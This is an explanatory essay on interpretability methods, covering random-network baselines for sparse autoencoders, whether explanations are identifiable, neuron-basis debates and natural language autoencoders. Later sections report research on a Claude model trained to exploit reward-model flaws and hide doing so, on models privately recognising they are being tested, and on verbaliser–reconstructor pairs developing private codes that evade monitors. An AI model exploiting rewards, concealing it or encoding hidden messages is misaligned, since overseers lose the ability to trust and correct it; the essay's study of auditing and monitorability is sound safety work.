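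With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network ties with the real one, p rises to 0.095, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The failure to find learned sentiment is therefore less conclusive than it sounds, especially since the real model's advantage grew in the later layers. Testing all 12 layers of BERT also raises the same problem of multiple tests as the salmon study. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, and meeting that stricter threshold would take at least 239 random networks.

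The comparison with the salmon is also imperfect. The dead fish could not have responded to the photographs, so the finding was false. A BERT with random weights, however, receives the actual words of the review, and "terrible" has the same embedding each time. If a probe can predict the review's sentiment from the activations, they do carry that information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training put it there.

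Méloux and colleagues call their random-network test "a very low bar". It rules out findings that require no learning, but a researcher who believes that a model works out the state before naming its capital should also test whether the model memorised the answer. Random networks can satisfy causal abstraction if the translation rule is flexible enough, so which explanations researchers allow matters as much as which rival hypothesis they test.

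### Controls that would give the scores more weight

The control a study needs depends on its claim. To show that a model has learned a concept, researchers need to compare it with random versions of the model. To show that training the dictionary uncovered the concept, they need a dictionary whose relevant part is random. For labels, that part is the encoder. Replacing the input with noise checks whether the scoring method can give a bad score at all. *Sanity Checks* recommends training its three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, using several training runs, and examining the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each score. This gap is more informative than the raw score. A sorting score of 0.72 looks good compared with 0.5, but much less so compared with the 0.64 that random directions scored.

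Interventions need controls too. Removing the Arabic-script feature made Bricken and colleagues' model worse at predicting Arabic, which could not have happened in an untrained network because it cannot predict Arabic to begin with. But removing another direction that correlates with Arabic might also do damage. The result would be stronger if random directions active on the same texts did much less damage when removed at the same strength. Before intervening, researchers can check whether a feature becomes active at all when its concept is present. This check takes very little computation and would have exposed all five of Bal's inactive matches.

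Rewording the input is another check. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising the number of features allowed to be active from 32 to 128 cut this rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, even though reconstruction improved. Some rare features may properly track wording, so it is not always a fault if they stop activating on a paraphrase. The check is more informative for a feature whose label names an abstract idea. If the feature really detects a single word, as most of those in the random networks seem to, it should stop activating when the paraphrase leaves that word out.

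## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

Even if a dictionary beats every random baseline, other dictionaries may do just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable in this sense if no incompatible explanation of the same behaviour meets the standards researchers have set.

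### Every account of a very small network

Researchers look for mechanisms in two main ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the activations for places where the network might carry out each step.

Researchers test the two strategies differently. For a circuit, they check how often its outputs match the whole network's. They then check whether an interpretation of its neurons is consistent, meaning that translating the neurons' states and following the algorithm gives the same result as running the network and translating afterwards. For a candidate algorithm, they copy internal states from the network's run on one input into its run on another, as in causal abstraction. They then measure interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share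 of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

A large network has too many circuits to check them all, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, using simple logical functions. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network matched them. They tried only two, and each reached an IIA of 100% in several places.

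One neuron can have several readings. Suppose that a and b are each 0 or 1, h = a + b, k = ReLU(a + b − 1), and the network outputs "true" when h − 2k is above 0.5. Over the four possible inputs, h is 0, 1, 1 and 2. A researcher could read h as "at least one input is true" by treating 1 and 2 alike, or as "exactly one input is true" by counting only the value 1. On the second reading, h already holds the answer and the output just repeats it. Both readings are consistent on all four inputs, but an intervention distinguishes them. If the researcher runs the network on (1, 1) and sets h to 1, the second reading predicts "true". But k is still 1, so h − 2k is −1 and the network outputs "false", as the first reading predicts.

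Interventions don't always leave a single algorithm, though. Here is a network with three neurons in its first layer and two in its second:

p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = ReLU(a + b − 1)

s = ReLU(p + q + r), t = ReLU(r)

It answers "true" when s − t is above 0.5.

| a, b | p | q | r | s | t | s − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
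| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR is "a without b, or b without a", and its two parts match p and q. Another is "at least one, but not both", and its parts match s and t. Since s − t always equals p + q, copying any of these four values from one input to another has exactly the effect predicted by the algorithm it belongs to, so both algorithms score 100%.

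Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible if they share a purpose and a way of simplifying but posit different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. These two accounts are incompatible by that definition, yet the network does what both describe, one in each layer. They conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the whole route from input to output. Some of the rival algorithms in the XOR experiment may be related in this way. That can't explain hundreds of accounts of a single circuit, but XOR has only four inputs, so a test has few chances to tell accounts apart. A language model has far more inputs to test an account on, but also far more places where an algorithm might seem to fit.

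### Dictionaries from different random starts

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random numbers set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features each on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only about 30% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart with a similar direction in another. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. But TopK SAEs recovered the most true features from artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which makes it harder to choose between the two types.

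Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. But the low overlap could also arise because the model has far more features than the dictionary has entries. Each run may then find a different sample of them, and two incomplete lists can both be correct. The overlap alone does not show whether the runs found different features or divided the same ones differently.

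Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that much of the instability is avoidable. They reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, since an average can be high while many pairs fall below a cut-off. Greater consistency also wouldn't prove that the features are correct. The transcoder in Olah's experiment would probably learn its memorising feature from any seed, because the sparsity penalty favours it.

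The decomposition depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the seed. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The split revealed a distinction they might not have thought to look for.

David Chanin and colleagues described a less desirable kind of splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature that seems to detect words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for the word "short" activates instead. A researcher who trusted the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the first letter.

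If some dictionary size were the right one, its features should be complete and indivisible. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They first moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, while others could only replace features it already had. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, treating each direction as an activation. The direction for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

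Small dictionaries leave things out, and the features of large ones are often combinations. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that the features of large ones are divisible, because the second SAE, like the first, is trained to produce sparse sums, and the model does not necessarily build a direction from others just because it can be written as their sum. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task or looking for indivisible units by some other method.

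### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers have also published conflicting accounts of small networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the account of the network that learned clock arithmetic to other mathematical groups. A group is a collection of operations, any two of which combine into a third. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group. A network trained on this group receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output the result of applying b and then a, written ab.

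Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement g by a table of numbers, the matrix ρ(g), in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network converts a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr(ρ(abc⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ then leaves every card where it was. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score Nanda and colleagues found for a single frequency.

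*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, gives a different account of networks trained on rearrangements of five and six items. Sorting the 120 rearrangements of five cards by where they send the top card gives five sets of 24, and each set is a coset. The paper reports neurons that responded according to cosets. Suppose that b moves the top card to third place, and a moves the third card to fifth place. Then ab moves the top card to fifth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer without matrix multiplication.

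The same measurements can support both accounts. Any quantity that depends only on where one card goes is also a weighted sum of the entries of a suitable matrix ρ, plus a constant. Finding that matrix entries explain most of a neuron's activity therefore does not rule out cosets. To that extent the accounts describe the same pattern, but only one includes a step in which the network multiplies matrices.

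Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues tried to settle the matter in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). On their account, each neuron projects the matrix for a onto one vector and the matrix for b onto another, adds the two results and applies ReLU. The vectors come from a small set that the matrices permute. This explains the cosets, since the rearrangements that send a given vector to the same place form a coset. Their account also needs no separate matrix multiplication step.

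They checked their account with a compact proof of the kind Gross and colleagues developed. For networks trained on the five-card group, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. This only partly settles the question, because more than half the networks fell short of that bound. But it is a reason not to conclude too quickly that a network has no single mechanism just because two accounts of it succeed. Here both accounts were incomplete, and a closer look at the weights produced a third that kept the best of each.

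### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, causal abstraction can in principle match a network to any algorithm.

In one version of causal abstraction, a reversible alignment map re-encodes each layer's activation as an equally long list of new variables. Researchers assign some of these variables to each step of the algorithm, copy their values from a run on one input into a run on another, and translate the result back into an activation. They usually use linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition doesn't require this.

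The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. It also concerns algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The core of the argument then goes as follows:

1. Since no two inputs share an activation, the activation identifies the input. Someone with a complete table could look up anything the algorithm computes from that input, even if the network never computes it.
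2. The map stores each of these values in a place of its own. It uses the remaining places to keep different inputs distinct, so that one can reverse it.
3. Copying a value from another input usually creates a combination that no input produces. The network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activation such a combination should stand for.
4. The map can therefore assign it any unused activation. It assigns one from which the later layers happen to give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

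Every intervention now succeeds, but only because the map contains the algorithm's predictions.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this happens in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. Language models with random weights can't do this, but they reached an IIA of 100% with a flexible map trained to make the interventions produce the expected outputs. The map could achieve this because the models' activations still differed from sentence to sentence.

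A second task was to judge whether "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. Flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% in small networks with random weights. Earlier researchers using linear maps had found the algorithm easier to locate in the first layer than in later ones. This pattern disappeared with flexible maps, but a researcher could easily have mistaken the pattern for a fact about where the network runs the algorithm.

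According to Sutter and colleagues, the problem does not arise with linear maps. A linear map applies the same fixed table of weights to every activation, so its output can't be set separately for each combination. But allowing only linear maps is justified only if networks store information linearly, and they sometimes don't. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, could store the order of the items in the size of their activation vectors rather than the direction, a code that a linear map would miss.

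With flexible maps, researchers find algorithms that aren't there, but restricting the maps may hide real ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, though their results suggest a partial solution. As the Pythia language models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. Researchers could compare how complex a map has to be for a trained network and for a random one, which would at least show whether training had made the algorithm easier to find. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so if a map fitted to one set of sentences still worked on very different ones, that would be better evidence than a perfect score on familiar sentences.

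### Whether the neurons are already the right parts

A stricter assumption than linearity is that networks store information in individual neurons. ReLU gives some reason to assume this, because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons a special set of axes for the layer, since rotating them freely would change what the network computes. If individual neurons were also interpretable, researchers would not have to choose among dictionaries that depend on a random seed and a size.

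Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removed one of the usual arguments for dictionaries. The field had turned to dictionaries because neurons looked polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues much more broadly that the field had misread the evidence, including some that he had helped to publish.

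His best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. After looking at the images again, he concluded that it detects V shapes. He attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron with one use gains related uses. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. When he retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

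Cammarata's figures for language models are preliminary. He counts the positive and negative values of a neuron separately and calls each a pole. In the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project of his at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the standard also changed. An article in the Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. He agrees that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

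Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are easier to understand than people thought. It was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. It has less obvious reason to favour neurons over dictionaries, since its *understanding and steering llama 3* describes earlier work built on an SAE.

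IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends partly on how general a description people will accept.

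Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can give a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. This objection would hold even if every label were correct, because labels for individual neurons don't describe what the neurons do together.

A companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs, called experts, for each token. Tigges and colleagues group texts by what a neuron does in the surrounding circuit rather than by whether the texts look alike. By this measure, most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages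 that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is easy because random text seldom resembles the description. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold, so explaining a single prediction involves more neurons in a larger model.

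In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) objects that these results depend on the texts used. Interpretability is partly meant to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold there.

The strongest independent support comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce "John" both in "John the Ripper", a password-cracking tool, and as the name of the fourth Gospel's author. The neuron has the same effect in both contexts, even though their topics are unrelated. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

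These findings make neurons a serious alternative to learned dictionaries, but they don't give a network a unique decomposition. Using neurons as the parts of an MLP determines the boundaries between parts, but not how to describe each part or how to group parts into steps. Changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap also found, even if most of them concern related things. Neurons also don't divide up the residual stream.

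### What could single out one account

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has just one ur-explanation. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness gives this some support. On any given input, the network goes through one sequence of activations, so two accounts that perfectly match that sequence and the causal links within it must also match each other. The definition excludes the many accounts that match only the network's outputs.

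The argument establishes that there is one process to explain, but there may be many ways to divide that process into parts. Perfect accuracy doesn't favour one rotated copy of a network over another, or von Neumann's definition of the natural numbers as sets over Zermelo's. Choosing the shortest or most readable account would reduce the options, but brevity and readability are reasons for people to prefer an account, not evidence that the others are false.

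How later layers use an activation is a better basis for choosing a decomposition. In the example of language and tone, it favoured a + b and a − b over a and b. Assumptions about linear or neuron-based encoding are more credible when such evidence supports them. But the evidence may not favour a single decomposition, because another layer might use a and b separately. The best decomposition would then depend on which layer's behaviour one wanted to explain.

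Méloux and colleagues consider giving up uniqueness and accepting any account that lets researchers predict and control the network. Those who think understanding needs a single account could adopt stricter criteria or require an account to pass several kinds of test. Pluralists allow accounts to coexist when they differ in purpose or level, but Méloux and colleagues held both the purpose and the way of simplifying fixed, so this defence would not apply to their results.

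### When two decompositions conflict

Two accounts differ only in grain if the state of the finer one always determines the state of the coarser one and they agree about every intervention that both can describe. The base64 features would pass this test if the single feature were active exactly when at least one of the three narrower ones was, and removing it had the same effect as removing all three. Absorption fails the test because the inactive "starts with S" feature would lead a researcher to the wrong prediction about "short".

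Two accounts can also be compatible when they are equally detailed. The two descriptions of the language-and-tone layer give the same predictions, so the people who use them disagree only if both claim to have found the variables that a particular later unit uses.

Two accounts of a network really conflict when they lead to different predictions for the same intervention, as (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) do. At most one prediction is right, and no choice of purpose or level of description will reconcile them. Similarly, Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. could both be right about patterns in the neurons, but not about whether the network multiplies matrices.

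Low overlap between dictionaries trained from different seeds does not prove that they conflict. Even if neither dictionary is a finer version of the other, features without close counterparts might still combine to describe the same changes. To test for a conflict, researchers could make one change to the network, describe it with each dictionary, and check whether both descriptions lead to the same prediction about later layers.

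Different decompositions can agree on a step in a computation while disagreeing about its parts, as when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the state in a transcoder. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through the neurons of a different model and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the model's answer. Applying both methods to one model would be a stricter comparison. If both found that the model identifies the state before the capital, and both predicted the same answers when researchers changed the model's representation of the state, that step would have better support than any single feature or neuron used to describe it.

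## Whether a description that restores an internal state says what the state does

Once researchers have chosen features or neurons as the parts of a network, they still have to describe what those parts do. Two automated methods now produce such descriptions. One labels a feature based on the texts that activate it. The other turns a whole activation into a passage of text, from which a second model tries to rebuild the activation. Both methods score a description by how well it predicts or restores activations, so a description may score well and still be wrong about what those activations do in the network.

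### Labels that predict activations

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of GPT-2's neurons, and other researchers soon applied the method to dictionary features. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. To score the label, a model uses it to predict the feature's activity on other text, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activity.

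Suppose a feature responds to instructions of any kind. In a test set of 1,000 passages, it is active on 95 of the 97 recipes and on five repair guides. The label "recipes" is wrong about two recipes and the five guides, so it is right about 993 of the 1,000 passages. On a collection of repair guides, the label would be wrong nearly every time. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI team itself pointed out this weakness in the score, which can't distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

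The label "instructions" would be more accurate, but it would still describe only what activates the feature. The feature might make the model number its steps, or later layers might not use it at all, and the label would score the same in both cases. Many features in AxBench, for example, detected a concept well but steered the model badly. Features from networks with random weights can also have high label scores.

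### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) they trained at Anthropic for three Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, so there is no dictionary to label. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

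The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the embedding of one token would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads these passages inside another fixed prompt. A learned formula then converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the text and R(z) is the estimate, training minimises the average of

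‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser can't, because it samples its tokens, and a sampled token can't be adjusted slightly to see how the error changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser. It receives −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward for each text it writes, and becomes more likely to write texts like those that earned high rewards.

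This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one broke off. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. The resulting reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance before any reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised large departures from the token probabilities the verbaliser had learned in the warm start.

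The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Their readable style comes from the warm start and the penalty, so the way they describe what a model expects or intends began with Claude's guesses about a hypothetical model.

### What NLA texts revealed about Claude

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The NLA's text for the line break mentioned rabbits several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

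Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to Claude's activation at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were incoherent. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when done at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

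Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the reply was in Russian, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They began to suspect faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language.

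The auditing test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor various sets of tools and asked it to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. With an NLA, the auditor could find the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. With sparse autoencoders, it found individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

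This is the best evidence that NLA texts can correctly describe something deeper than the topic of a conversation, because the researchers knew the right answer. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also held information about the invented study, and some of its text may have come from that information instead of the activation. The researchers had also added a grading rule to credit evidence found inside the model, after judging that the earlier rules gave it too little weight. The choice of layer mattered too, since texts from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular quirks but never reward models.

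Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that NLA texts often contain false statements about the conversation, such as invented quotations. The verbaliser is a complete language model, so its text may include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains, and readers can't trace a given claim to a particular part of the activation. Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible to put into words. An NLA can't show what algorithm a model runs or how its representations combine across layers. The researchers advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other methods.

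### Identifying a state and characterising it

Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs are useful for suggesting hypotheses. They object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that the text explains the activation. To earn a high reward, a text has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to describe what the activation does.

Their example is a text with two clauses. The first describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second interprets the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to restore the activation. If so, deleting the second would leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing the second with a false interpretation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reward only by as much as the new words moved the reconstruction towards or away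 from the activation.

A false clause could even reduce the error more than a true one. When the activation and its reconstruction both have length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Suppose the first clause alone gives a reconstruction 30 degrees from the activation, adding the true interpretation brings it to 29 degrees, and adding the false one instead brings it to 28. The errors are about 0.268, 0.251 and 0.234, so training would favour the false interpretation.

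The same problem arises even without an extra clause. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first hints at how Texas helps a model get from Dallas to Austin. If the reconstructor recovers only what the two phrases share, as Šekrst and Geld suppose for simplicity, both phrases would get the same score. Swapping Texas for California in the model, by contrast, tests Texas's role directly.

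In the editing experiments, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered what Claude wrote, so the words that interpret a state do seem to matter. A second experiment is more persuasive, because the edited words did not name the new output. Claude's instructions rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Claude usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the text captured what Claude believed about the reward.

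Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word picks out a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces an activation in that region. To settle the separate question of whether the state has the role the word suggests, the researchers steered the model and watched its output. A word that picked out the same region but described it wrongly would have had an equally high reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld also think the reward experiment leaves open whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers, since steering would affect all three in the same way.

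The first part of this answer is convincing, because the steering supports the claim about reward without relying on the score. The second part requires more than most explanations of the behaviour need. If changing "rewarded" to "penalised" reliably changes the answer from even to odd, the text describes something about the reward that influences the choice, whether or not we should call it a belief. But the experiment is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered Claude's choice of even or odd, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result on the public version of the model.

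It is harder to check whether Claude privately recognises that it is being tested, because nobody can observe the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this in NLA texts from 50 randomly chosen tokens of each transcript. They found signs in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. They found signs more often when they steered the model towards awareness of testing, and tended to find them less often when they made the prompts more realistic.

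Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking the artificial style of the prompts would behave in the same way. The steering result is the hardest to explain by prompt style, because steering leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers computed the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the verbaliser may just have been describing what they had added.

### Removing and changing claims

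If reconstruction rewarded accuracy, true claims should contribute more to it than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting single claims from NLA texts. On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the conversation worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were too noisy to verify individual claims. All the claims described the conversation, so the test has no direct bearing on claims about the model's processing.

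Šekrst and Geld say this ordering is what one would expect if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the right topic. They add that pressure towards truth should have made false claims rarer as training went on, but their rate stayed roughly flat. The deletion test alone can't show whether the reconstructor responds to truth or to closeness to the topic, because true claims about a conversation are usually also the closest to its topic.

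Zhang and Turner gave one natural language autoencoder (NLA) a warm start consisting of implausible claims about the text and compared it with a standard NLA. According to Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, it explained 68% of the variance after training, against 70% for the standard NLA. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one. Reinforcement learning had lowered the standard NLA's figure from 21% after its warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the post that presents the experiment, avoids calling the implausible claims false because they might still describe the model's computation. That seems unlikely for most of them. The result shows that very different texts can restore the same activations almost equally well.

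Denamganaï tested whether a reconstructor can distinguish true descriptions from false ones, using 40 conversations and a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each conversation, he ran several candidate texts through the reconstructor and ranked them by how closely each result matched the real activation. This ranking should be easier than a human monitor's task, because the monitor never sees the activation.

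The NLA's own text beat texts written for other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in the text, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The altered texts picked out their own activation from among all 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

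A false claim can leave the reconstruction error almost unchanged because of the direction in which it moves the estimate. The reconstructor's estimate is typically 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. Similarly, someone who stands 22 metres from a target and steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up about 22.06 metres away. Making one claim false raised the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, whereas lightly rewording a text without changing its meaning raised it by 1.78 degrees.

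However, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original text was true. If half of the claims were already false before they were altered, and the reconstructor had no preference between two falsehoods, the 60.2% would correspond to about 70% on true claims. The experiment therefore probably understates how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. It also tested only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation.

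Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, had already drawn this kind of distinction. Denamganaï reports that Chalnev's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the two models were working together, rather than as evidence that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were better than his method at classifying the same activations. A decent summary of a conversation can distinguish it from hundreds of others without mentioning anything the model does with what it has read.

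### Private codes

A verbaliser and reconstructor trained together could also develop a code, in which a phrase stands for something other than its ordinary meaning. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes using texts made by filling in a template, so he knew which facts each activation could contain. He replaced each claim in the NLA's text with a false alternative and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction became noticeably worse.

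In all five runs with standard training, some claims were false but grounded, meaning that the reconstructor relied on them. The share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points, depending on the run. In one case the code used a blank whose value the model had not yet read. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. True claims remained grounded, but the grounded share of coded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, so evidently only the original pair shared the code.

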